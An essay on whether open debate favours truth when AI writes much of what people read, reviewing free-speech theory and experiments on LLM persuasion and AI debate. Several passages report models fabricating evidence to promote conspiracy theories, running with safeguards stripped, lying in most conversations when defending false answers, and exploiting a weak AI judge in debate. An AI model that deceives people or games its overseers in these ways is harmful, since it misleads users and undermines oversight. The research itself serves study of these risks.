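# Does truth win out when much of what people read is made by AI?

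## The claim that truth wins out, and the premises it needs

The claim that truth wins out means that if people are free to argue, more of them will end up accepting true claims than false ones. It is one of the oldest arguments for freedom of speech, and American lawyers know it as the "marketplace of ideas". Gentzkow and Shapiro write in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* that it has heavily influenced the political traditions, legal doctrine and regulatory policy of the United States. Courts still rely on it. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a penalty for falsely claiming to hold the Medal of Honor, and Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "the remedy for speech that is false is speech that is true". The law professor David Pozen argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Truth Drives Out Lies and Other Misinformation* that there has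 never been solid evidence that truth wins out in this way.

Outside the courts, people rely on the same belief whenever they assume that a lie will be exposed, or that an idea that has survived years of argument is probably sound. The belief is worth re-examining now that artificial intelligence (AI) systems write much of what people read and answer many questions that people used to settle by comparing sources.

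### What Milton, Mill and Holmes claimed

In 1644, the English poet John Milton argued in *Areopagitica* against a rule that an official licenser must approve books before printing. He asked "who ever knew Truth put to the worse in a free and open encounter?" and added that Truth is "strong next to the Almighty" and needs no licensing to win. Some of his confidence may have come from a belief that God would reveal the truth to those who looked for it. His claim also covers only free and open encounters, so it doesn't apply when one side cannot afford to print or the audience hears only one speaker.

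John Stuart Mill gave the argument its fullest form two centuries later, and he was more critical of it than most people who cite him. In *On Liberty* (1859), he called the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution "one of those pleasant falsehoods which men repeat after one another". The Reformation, he wrote, broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and each time the authorities put it down. He argued that people are no more zealous for truth than for error, so enough punishment will stop either. Mill kept a smaller claim, that a true opinion may disappear several times, but over the ages someone will generally rediscover it, until one rediscovery falls in a tolerant period and gains too much support for anyone to suppress it. Even if history bears him out, the advantage may take centuries to show.

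Mill thought truth would do better without persecution, with wrong opinions that "gradually yield to fact and argument". He attributed this to people's ability to correct their mistakes through discussion and experience together, rather than to good judgement, since he considered ninety-nine people in a hundred incapable of judging any matter that is not self-evident. Experience supplies feedback, meaning information from outside the discussion that shows whether a belief was right. Discussion is needed to interpret that feedback, because the meaning of most facts is not obvious.

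Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes introduced the market metaphor in his dissent in *Abrams v. United States* (1919), in which the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of people who had handed out antiwar leaflets. Holmes wrote that time "has upset many fighting faiths" and that the best test of a thought's truth is its power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market" (quoted in Shiffrin, *Marketplace of Ideas*).

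Holmes's version of the claim can mean something different from Milton's. The legal scholar Michael Dorf, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reads Holmes as holding that the market makes truth, whereas Milton thought that people discover it. Ho and Schauer (2015), in *Testing the Marketplace of Ideas*, agree that Holmes was probably thinking of rival political programmes, such as socialism and capitalism. They point out that if winning makes an idea true, no evidence could count against the claim that truth wins. The definition also fails for matters of fact. Phrenology, the practice of reading character from the shape of the skull, was popular with both the public and scientists in the nineteenth century, even though it was false.

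That example comes from Schauer (2009). *Facts and the First Amendment* also argues that none of the three men was writing about checkable facts. Milton wanted to publish a pamphlet on divorce. Mill's examples are mostly religious and moral, and he conceded that in mathematics there is nothing to be said on the wrong side. Applying their confidence to vaccines or election results is a later extension that needs its own support.

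### Four readings of the claim

Once the idea that winning defines truth is out of the way, people who say that truth wins out may still mean any of four things:

- Truth wins every open encounter.
- Truth wins on average.
- Truth wins eventually.
- Open discussion does better than any alternative, such as censorship.

A single clear counterexample, such as phrenology, refutes the claim that truth wins every encounter with falsehood. Hardly anyone defends this version when pressed, though much rhetoric sounds like it.

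The claim about averages is more serious. It is that true claims have a *truth advantage*, meaning that they persuade or spread better because they are true, when effort and skill on both sides are equal. Effort has to be held equal because a true claim can have this advantage and still lose if its opponents spend ten times as much on the false version. If matched pairs of true and false claims, equally well argued, did equally well with an audience, that would be evidence against a truth advantage. Such tests are hard to design because, as Ho and Schauer explain, an experimenter cannot easily vary at random whether "I won the Medal of Honor" is true without also changing who is speaking.

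Research has found that things other than truth also lead people to believe a statement. Audiences tend to accept what a confident speaker says, for instance, though confidence is a poor guide to whether a statement is true. Schauer's list of other causes includes charisma, repetition, pictures, and agreement with what the hearer already thinks. None of this shows that truth has no advantage, but it suggests that truth is one influence among many, and perhaps not a large one.

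The claim that truth wins eventually has a different weakness: it sets no deadline. The judge Richard Posner, whom Ho and Schauer quote, allowed the process "decades, perhaps even centuries". No surviving error can then count against the claim, because a defender can always ask for more time. The claim is testable only if it includes a deadline, such as before the election or before the patient chooses a treatment.

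Laboratory work can at least show what the slow process might look like. Ho and Schauer describe an experiment by Mark MacNeil and Muzafer Sherif, built on earlier research with an optical illusion, in which planted participants gave wrong answers. After they left, the researchers followed the group's answers over successive generations of participants. Plausible false answers influenced the group for a while, and then its answers drifted back to what people would have said without the planted participants. Those answers were also wrong, so an error can fade without the truth replacing it.

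The comparative claim is the hardest to refute. Refuting it requires showing that people would end up with more true beliefs under some other arrangement, and it can hold even if the other three claims fail. Suppose open discussion settles on the truth in four disputes out of ten, and censorship would do so in three. Open discussion then fails to reach the truth in most disputes, and may never reach it in some, but it still does better than censorship.

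Whether truth wins out is difficult to measure, partly because people react to the rules. If lies about winning medals multiply, listeners grow sceptical and start checking, which gives someone a reason to build a public database of winners. A law that punishes such lies may remove that reason, and Ho and Schauer suggest it could therefore leave people believing more false claims in the long run. There is also no settled way to score the outcome. Schauer imagines a society of a hundred people in which twenty believe a truth, ten believe its opposite and seventy have no view. In a second society, forty believe the truth, fifty believe its opposite and ten have no view. The second has twice as many people who are right and five times as many who are wrong, so it is unclear which society knows more.

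### Why a competitive market need not deliver truth

The argument for open discussion is older than the economic terms now attached to it. Coase (1974) quotes the economist Aaron Director's remark that people urged a free market in intellectual life long before they urged one in goods. Still, the word "market" suggests an optimistic conclusion, that competition should improve ideas as it improves bread and cars. The philosopher Alvin Goldman and the economist James Cox took the suggestion literally and asked what economic theory implies about competition among ideas.

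Goldman and Cox (1996) begin *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* by stating the thesis precisely, as the claim that people will possess more truth in total if market mechanisms alone regulate speech than if the state, or private bodies acting outside the market, also regulate it.

The best-known result about what competitive markets maximize is the First Welfare Theorem. As The Conversation's *The marketplace for ideas can fail* summarizes it, the theorem holds that under the right conditions competitive markets allocate resources with maximum efficiency. An allocation is efficient in this sense if no rearrangement could give one person more of what they want without giving somebody else less. Efficiency is therefore defined by what people want, without reference to truth.

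An ideal market in speech supplies true statements only so far as people prefer them to whatever else they could get for the same money and attention. People want truth, but they also want comfort, entertainment, and justifications for what they already believe. Moore (2023), in *Post-Truth Politics and the Competition of Ideas*, argues that even a market that worked properly would track some mixture of truth and satisfaction, and calls this the most fundamental objection to the market metaphor. If newspaper readers enjoy the horoscope and skip the astronomy column, newspapers will print more horoscopes, and an economist would see nothing wrong with that market.

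Real markets in information are also far from ideal, because buyers often cannot judge the product. Goldman and Cox note that someone who buys information does not know beforehand what the message will be, and may still be unable to tell whether it is true after receiving it. They cite the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars, in which buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one will pay only a middling price, so owners of sound cars stop selling. Sellers of good products do have a reason to disclose their quality, since buyers will treat silence as a bad sign, but this works only where somebody can verify the information and liars face a penalty. Both conditions may hold for a car's mileage, but neither holds for most political claims.

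This argument removes one reason to expect truth to win, but it doesn't show that truth loses. If most people want accurate information on most subjects, a market that serves their wants will supply a good deal of it. The argument is also a stronger objection to Holmes than to Mill, who, as Moore points out, never used the market metaphor in *On Liberty*. Mill's model was closer to a parliamentary debate in front of an audience that judges, so his hopes depend on how well people argue and judge.

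In *Free Speech, Fake News, and Democracy* (2020), Goldman and the lawyer and policy scholar Daniel Baker later observed that institutions whose job is to find facts often restrict speech. Judges let only eyewitnesses and qualified experts testify, and few people think trials would go better if anyone could offer an opinion. The Securities and Exchange Commission limits what people may say while selling stocks. *The Worst Test of Truth* (Joo, 2014) draws a similar lesson from mail fraud law, which is based on the assumption that markets are particularly bad at identifying the truth.

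This is good evidence against the comparative claim if the claim means that open discussion beats every alternative everywhere. It is weaker evidence about public debate at large, because a court has one narrow question and a judge constrained by rules and appeals, and people barred from testifying can still speak freely outside court. Goldman and Baker note that no controlled experiment has shown an open marketplace to be superior, but they also cite none that shows it to be inferior.

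### The reply from distrust

One defense of open discussion does not depend on truth winning out. Whittington (2024), in *Should We Trust the Censor?*, separates the decision about what speech to forbid from the decision about who will judge whether a particular remark falls under the rule. Most argument concerns the first decision, but Whittington's objection concerns the second. Even if he were sure that some kind of speech was worthless and harmful, he would hesitate to ban it, because he expects censors to be overzealous and biased.

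He illustrates this with the history of "fighting words." In 1942 the Supreme Court allowed the punishment of insults likely to provoke an immediate breach of the peace. Case after case then reached the Court in which police had arrested someone for swearing at them. Milton described a less obvious version of the problem, writing that even an unusually judicious licenser is obliged by his job to pass only what people already accept.

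Joshi, in *The Censor's Burden*, reaches a similar conclusion without questioning the censor's motives. He assumes a censor who reasons ideally and without bias but is not omniscient, and argues that the case for censorship still usually fails because evidence arrives over time. A researcher whose reasonably large study shows that one thing causes another may be justified in believing the result, but not in ignoring the next study, which may fail to replicate it. A censor who blocks other people's evidence is like a researcher who ignores later studies. To justify blocking it, the censor needs strong grounds for thinking that future evidence will be weak, misleading or absent. Joshi argues that this standard is more demanding than the standard for knowledge, and that censors can meet it on hardly any complex empirical question.

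These arguments make the comparative claim plausible, at least where the alternative is a censor with real power. They give much less support to the other versions. A bad censor is a reason to keep discussion open, but it gives us no reason to expect the discussion to end in true belief. Someone could agree completely with Whittington and still think that most people will be wrong about some important matter for the next thirty years.

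Some restrictions also do not need a censor in Joshi's sense. He does not count a website that removes spam bots as a censor, and he treats action against made-up stories that their own publishers do not believe as a measure against deception, not sincere opinion. Pozen, who also doubts that officials have special access to the truth, thinks this leaves democracies in a bind, because they need both better protection against lies and more humility about who can identify them, and more speech will not do much for either.

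### The seven premises, and where AI comes in

Anyone who expects open discussion to lead people to true beliefs, and not just to do less harm than censorship, relies on something like the following argument.

1. A true case persuades people better than a false one when both sides argue with equal effort and skill.
2. Repetition does not stand in for evidence, so people do not come to believe a claim merely because they have met it before.
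3. Refuted claims lose their influence on the people who accept the refutation.
4. True claims spread at least as well as false ones.
5. True claims reach the people who need them.
6. When people pool their judgements, the result approaches the truth.
7. People find the remaining errors in time, before the decisions that depend on them.

The argument doesn't need every premise to hold perfectly. If repetition adds a little credibility to false claims but good evidence adds much more, truth still comes out ahead. Different versions of the argument also need different premises. Mill's claim about rediscovery could be right even if false claims spread faster in every generation, but nearly all seven premises must hold for truth to win out in time for a voter who has to decide within days. The premise about pooling also assumes *independence*, meaning that people's errors don't share a common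 cause. If they do, the errors will add up instead of canceling out.

AI bears on these premises in two ways, both mainly through large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text to write answers and hold conversations. Developers first train a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of writing, and then to follow instructions and give replies that people find useful. The first stage rewards a likely continuation whether or not it is true, so any accuracy a model has comes from regularities in the text, from the later training, or from sources it looks up while answering.

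One way AI can affect whether truth wins out is by producing *generated content*, which is text, images, audio or video made by an AI system. Dorf notes that people can now easily make and distribute pictures and recordings that seem real. This makes speaking easier for everybody, including people who spread *misinformation*, meaning false or misleading claims, whether or not the person passing them on means to deceive. Honest speakers benefit in the same way, so the change does not automatically favour falsehood. But it makes the premises about repetition and spread less secure, and it gives the people who have time to check claims more to check.

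AI also answers questions directly, so a person who once read several sources that disagreed can now ask an LLM and read a single reply. Milton pictured truth and falsehood grappling in front of an audience, but this reader may never see the disagreement, because the model's training and selection of sources have already shaped the answer. That could help if the model weighs evidence better than the reader would. But when millions of people ask the same few systems, a mistake in one can mislead many of them at once.

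## Whether a true case persuades better than a false one

Ho and Schauer raised the problem that it is hard to change whether a claim is true without also changing who is speaking. This problem is much smaller when the speaker is an LLM. A researcher can tell the same model to argue for a claim with one listener and against it with the next, with otherwise identical instructions, so skill and effort are close to equal on both sides. The truth advantage in these tests is small and depends heavily on what the listener already knows and what rules the speaker has to follow.

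### The same model on both sides

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. They rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 continued. They then exchanged a few messages with a model instructed either to promote or to debunk the theory, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the case against the theory was nearly always the true one.

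The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which extra training had removed almost all the safeguards, and the instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points on average when the model promoted it and fell by 12.1 when the model debunked it, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the standard GPT-4o, which still had its safeguards. It complied with the request to promote conspiracies in 97% of conversations. Belief rose by 11.9 points when it promoted the theory and fell by 12.9 when it debunked it.

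Participants didn't seem to notice anything wrong with the false case. In both experiments, they rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's and said they got more new information from it. They also found it less adversarial, perhaps because its arguments supported something they already half believed. They judged the two models about equally unbiased.

Truth had one advantage that these averages don't show. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. Promotion persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to drop it almost completely. Part of this gap may come from the scale, since the average participant started at 55 and had more room to fall than to rise. But the pattern appeared again in the last experiment, which used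 different models.

The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the promoting conversation, participants read a notice that the AI might have lied to them, then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o that rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The conditions for correction were about as favourable as they could be, because it came immediately, participants had been warned of possible deceit, and the correcting model had a transcript of the first conversation.

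### What lying adds

Costello and colleagues' third experiment tested whether a false case needs lies to persuade as well as a true one. They told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Debunking was about as effective as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but promotion raised belief by only 4.6 points.

Two things weakened the false case. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was told to promote a conspiracy theory, it failed to do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. In the rest, the model argued for the theory with accurate material, but its effect was only about two thirds as large as when it was free to make things up.

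When both sides have to stick to the facts, the true side has better facts to use. This is probably what most people mean when they say the facts are on their side. But this truth advantage appeared only because someone imposed a rule, and the rule barely constrained the honest side, since most of the debunking model's claims were already accurate. These conditions are closer to a trial, where witnesses face penalties for perjury, than to an open marketplace where anybody may say anything.

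Even with the rule, the false case still raised belief somewhat. Costello and colleagues attribute this to *paltering*, using true statements to create a false impression. Someone promoting the aircraft theory could say, truthfully, that some governments seed clouds to make rain and that armies have secretly released test substances over cities, but leave out that the trails behind aircraft are mostly ice. A fact-checker checking each claim would find nothing false. Paltering seems to have mattered in the unrestricted experiments too. Among conversations promoting the false case, the quarter with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second.

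Research on political persuasion also suggests that lies add little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Most of these issues are policy questions with no true side, so the experiment can show whether accurate supporting statements persuade better, but not whether true conclusions do.

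Models persuaded people by giving them more information. Models told to offer facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive, and each additional checkable claim went with a further shift of about 0.3 points. But when one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Training a set of open models for persuasion also made them slightly less accurate.

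Hackenburg and colleagues found evidence that the falsehoods weren't what made the models persuasive. When they told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. Across all their conditions, after accounting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that having more inaccurate ones helped. The inaccuracies more likely arose because a model pressed to produce 25 factual claims in one short chat runs out of solid ones and adds others that merely sound right. On this evidence, false supporting claims persuade no better than true ones, but not clearly worse either.

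### Newer models, and what people would post

The fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues compared four of the most advanced models at the time, with their normal safeguards and with permission to invent evidence. Three readily promoted conspiracies. The table compares their results with those for GPT-4o.

| Model in the experiments by Costello and colleagues | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking | Share of false claims when promoting |
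|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

Neither the true case nor the false one was consistently more persuasive. Claude and Grok raised belief somewhat more than they lowered it, and Gemini did the reverse. Claude's share of false claims was about half that of Gemini and Grok, yet it raised belief at least as much as either of them. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this result agrees with what Hackenburg and colleagues found about fabrication.

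The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, made a real attempt to promote the conspiracy in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and average belief fell by 14 points. People who talked to GPT-5.2 were therefore likely to move towards the truth whatever its instructions were. That is good news, but it reflects how OpenAI built the model and doesn't show that true arguments are naturally stronger. A company that wanted the opposite result could presumably build a model that produced it.

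Costello and colleagues also asked these participants to write a social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. On this measure, debunking had a much larger effect than promotion. After debunking, the share of people who would post in favour of the conspiracy fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Promotion by Claude or Grok raised the share who would post in favour by less than 9 points, which could have been chance, and promotion by Gemini had no clear effect. Counting only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as promotion.

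The gap remained even among people whose private belief had not moved in the direction the AI argued for. It therefore seems to come from caution about what one says in public, and the researchers cite earlier work showing that sharing false stories damages a person's reputation. If so, the advantage may belong to respectable claims more than to true ones. Nearly all the theories in the experiment were both false and disreputable, so the results can't show which of the two made people cautious. People might share a false claim more freely if it sounded respectable. The posts were also imaginary, because the researchers did not think it ethical to get people to publish conspiracy theories, so the results may not match what people share on real platforms.

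### Listeners who already know something

Everyone in those experiments began unsure. That makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out people who already have good reason to believe the truth, who might be expected to be harder to persuade of something false.

A quiz can test whether a true case persuades better than a false one, because each question has a right answer and some people know it. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders for winning them over to an assigned answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Other quiz takers talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, which had the same task. People who worked alone got 70.2% of questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for correct answers and fell to 55.1% when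 it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders moved accuracy by 7.8 points in either direction.

Truth had a clear advantage over falsehood when measured by the share of available answers each one changed. Claude lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 percentage points when it argued for false answers and raised it by 12.2 when it argued for true ones, but there were fewer wrong answers to correct than right ones to spoil. If 70% of answers would have been right anyway, an honest persuader can improve only the other 30%. Claude corrected about 41% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 22% of the right ones. The shares were 26% and 11% for human persuaders, and about 34% and 23% for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model tested in a second experiment.

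But many people with a wrong answer are guessing, and people who are guessing are easy to persuade. A better test would compare people who are equally confident in their answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. They wrote 30 deliberately hard questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. One was whether a billiard ball or a copy of the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Participants answered all 30, said how confident they were, and then discussed five with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer.

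In the first experiment, the last of these conversations was about a question on which the participant felt very unsure, and the adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, always argued against the participant's answer. It won people over 82% of the time when arguing for the wrong answer and 76% of the time when arguing for the right one, but the difference was not significant. Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage when they pooled four experiments and took confidence into account. A true case was only about 1 percentage point more likely than a false one to win over people who were 50% confident in their first answer, but about 17 points more likely to win over people who were 90% confident.

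As confidence went from 50% to 90%, the adviser's estimated success fell from 82% to 60% against people who were right, but only from 83% to 77% against people who were wrong. Stubbornness alone can't explain this difference, because it would protect wrong answers as well as right ones. People who are confidently right may have reasons they can return to when challenged, while people who are confidently wrong may find that their reasons don't hold up. The pooled analysis was exploratory, so the exact figures may change, but this is the best evidence in the one-sided experiments that truth has some persuasive force of its own.

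The persuasive advantage of a true case is limited. Participants gave only 21% of their answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. Outside the laboratory, people tend to ask an AI about things they don't know, where the advantage was close to zero. Participants' ratings of their own expertise in physics did not predict how well they resisted persuasion, although people who enjoy thinking hard resisted a little better.

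The advantage also depended on giving an argument. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a message stating which answer was correct, with no reasons. These messages were no more persuasive when they were true. In conversation, under the same conditions, true answers won 81% of the time and false ones 48%. Mill would have expected this, since he thought discussion brought out the difference between truth and falsehood.

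Discussion favors the true case partly because some falsehoods are hard to keep defending. Models conceded that the participant was right in 8% of the conversations where they had a false answer to defend, but in only one of 1,467 where they had a true one. Many of these concessions came from a single puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The false answer was that the starter would reach half its day-ten size on day five, but the correct answer is day nine. Anyone who works through the puzzle can see the error, and the model defending the false answer conceded more than half the time.

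This protection may not last, because a model that follows instructions better is also better at defending a falsehood without conceding. For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues used the newer GPT-5, which conceded in none of 702 conversations. They had also dropped the questions that caused most of the trouble, but on the remaining questions the older model had still conceded about 5% of the time when its answer was false.

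Models that are free to lie seem to do so rather than mislead people with true statements. In these experiments, an LLM with a false answer to defend made false statements in 94% of conversations. Persuaders misled people without saying anything false in barely 1% of all conversations, although the researchers warn that misleading statements are hard to classify. Together with the results from Costello and colleagues, this suggests that a ban on false claims would push a determined persuader towards a kind of deception that is harder to detect.

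### Whether people learn whom to trust

People might cope with this by learning which advisers are reliable. Jones and colleagues tested that by giving some participants an adviser that was right in each of the first four conversations and others an adviser that was wrong in all four. In the last conversation of the third experiment, both kinds of adviser tried to talk participants out of a correct answer they were very sure of. When participants had been shown the right answer after each conversation, the reliable adviser succeeded 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a significant difference.

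Participants without feedback often rejected the unreliable adviser's false claims but didn't conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Trust in the AI generally started high and fell only when participants saw proof that it had been wrong.

Liu and colleagues had more hopeful results. Over ten questions, quiz takers became less likely to follow Claude when it argued for wrong answers, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while its success with right answers held steady. Quiz takers who had seen through one false argument were also less likely to follow Claude afterwards. Several differences between the two experiments could explain the different results. Liu and colleagues paid people for accuracy and told them beforehand that the other party might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful. People may learn distrust from their own judgement when they have money at stake and a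 reason to be suspicious, but most probably don't approach an ordinary chatbot that way.

### When one side argues better

A truth advantage is defined for cases argued with equal skill, but in practice skill is rarely equal. In written conversation, AI now persuades people better than human experts do, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). A year earlier, Hackenburg and colleagues had suggested this could happen because a model can produce far more information during a conversation than a person can.

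The last experiment by Jones and colleagues used both human and LLM advisers, and half of them had to defend a false answer in the final conversation. Human advisers won people over 65% of the time with a true answer and 33% with a false one. LLM advisers did so 78% of the time with a true answer and 63% with a false one, so an LLM defending a falsehood was about as persuasive as a person defending the truth.

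The human advisers did worst when they had to defend a false answer after giving the right one themselves. They succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 43% when they believed the false answer. People seem to be bad at arguing for what they think is untrue, either because they find it awkward or because they can't come up with reasons. Some of the truth advantage in ordinary conversation may come from this weakness, which an LLM may not share. The experiment was too small to confirm that the truth advantage is smaller for LLMs than for people.

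If it is smaller, then finding an argument convincing is weaker evidence that its conclusion is true than it used to be. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone argues for it. At the rates above, when a human adviser persuades someone of the claim, it has about a 66% chance of being true, because 65 of every 98 successes are for true answers. When the LLM persuades someone, the chance is about 55% (78 of 141). If true and false cases were equally persuasive, the chance would be 50%, and being persuaded would be no evidence that the claim is true.

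A philosophical paper, *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, argues that if AI becomes far more persuasive than humans without becoming reliably truthful, people will have less justification for any belief they form by listening to arguments. This includes true beliefs they reach through sound arguments, because they can't tell a sound argument from a very good imitation. The paper's argument is strongest for someone who hears only one persuader and has no other way to check, and weaker where someone on the other side can answer.

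### Two sides in front of a judge

In all the experiments so far, each listener heard from only one persuader. Milton's claim was about what happens when an audience hears the true and false cases argued against each other, so these experiments may not test it fairly.

AI researchers have built something close to Milton's encounter because they expect that people will have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides who is right. The method relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. An honest debater can attack any point in a liar's case and needs to find only one that fails. The judge then only has to follow the dispute over that point. If the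 assumption is correct, systems that learn to win debates will learn to tell the truth.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where one AI argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that the early results were mixed. Short debates did not help people answer questions about a text, but debate later did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used LLMs as debaters in that setting and found that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

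With a single adviser, greater skill had the opposite effect. *Confirmation bias (2025)* describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. This contrast is some of the best support for Milton's version of the claim. Persuasive skill can mislead an audience that hears only one side, but when both sides speak, each can use its skill to expose the other's mistakes.

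The debaters in those experiments may have helped judges only by passing on facts from a text the judges could not see. When later researchers removed the hidden text, judges who saw a debate did not reliably do better than judges who answered on their own.

Two recent experiments tested human judges on factual claims about the world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical masks at blocking bacteria and viruses. After a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, both with references to cite, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. After a conversation with a single adviser, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both the sceptical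 and mainstream groups.

The single adviser was more persuasive when it was right. It changed the judge's mind in 75% of the sessions where it correctly contradicted a judge who was wrong, and in 51% of those where it wrongly contradicted a judge who was right. But the judges started out right in 140 of these sessions and wrong in only 83, so the adviser created 71 mistakes and corrected 62. A population that is mostly right can therefore become less accurate after hearing equal numbers of true and false arguments, even if each true argument is more persuasive.

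Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 play both debaters on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Human judges were correct 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Judges who had a single adviser instead went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The debate group's improvement is encouraging, but it started below the 50% that guessing would give. Part of the rise may only be a return to that level, and the final score is less than eight points above it.

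Results were less consistent when an AI judged the debates. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also gave copies of the same model true or false starting beliefs, let them judge a debate, and then had them discuss it in small panels. Copies in the minority were more likely to give up a correct view than a wrong one. The researchers say this could challenge the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but that the copies with false beliefs may instead have followed their instructions more closely. Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern.

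### Falsehoods too complicated to refute

Debate rests on the assumption that an honest debater needs to find only one flaw. A more basic problem with this assumption, known as *obfuscated arguments*, is that the debater may be unable to find the flaw. Suppose a dishonest debater presents a case with a thousand plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false, perhaps from separate evidence, without being able to say where the argument fails. If the judge has time to examine only ten steps and nobody can say which ten to choose, the chance that they include the wrong one is 1%.

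Some true conclusions need long arguments, so a judge who rejects every argument that is too long to check will reject some sound ones. A dishonest debater can insist that a sound long argument has a mistake in it somewhere, just as an honest debater can about a flawed one, and the judge can't tell which complaint is honest.

Researchers, including Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2025, have proposed forms of debate meant to reduce the problem. We can't tell from the experiments with human judges whether these forms work. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard because the subject was unfamiliar, and that they did not require many steps of reasoning. A claim about cloth masks mostly doesn't require many steps either, since one good study may settle it. Carro and colleagues also cite work in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge learned to exploit its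 mistakes, even though the judge's accuracy on mathematical problems improved.

Many public disputes look more like the thousand-step case. Whether a tax cut will pay for itself depends on a long series of estimates about how people and companies will respond. An expert who is sure a forecast is wrong may need weeks to find out why, and the audience will probably have stopped listening by then. The laboratory debates also had equal turns, equally skilled speakers and a judge who read both sides before deciding, and few public arguments meet even those conditions.

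## How repetition makes claims seem true

When an argument is too long to check, people have to judge its conclusion some other way, and the easiest is by whether it sounds familiar. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect* and have found it in well over a hundred experiments. The second premise, that people do not come to believe a claim merely because they have met it before, is therefore false if taken literally. It is less clear how much the effect matters compared with everything else that shapes belief.

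### The standard experiment

Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino ran the first version of this experiment in 1977. Participants rated how true they thought plausible but obscure statements were. Some were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some were false ("The capybara is the largest of the marsupials"). *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes how participants came back two and four weeks later and rated lists that mixed old statements with new ones. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, report that ratings of the repeated statements rose with each session, as much for the false ones as for the true ones.

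In most later experiments, people first see some statements while doing a task unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each one is. Minutes, days or weeks later, they see the same statements mixed with new ones and rate how true each is. Different people see different statements twice, so the statements themselves can't explain why the repeated ones get higher truth ratings.

In 2010, Alice Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies and found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.53 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). When they compared ratings of the same statement before and after repetition, the difference was 0.39. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They saw signs that small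 studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. After correcting for this, they estimated the effect at 0.37, which is small but well above zero.

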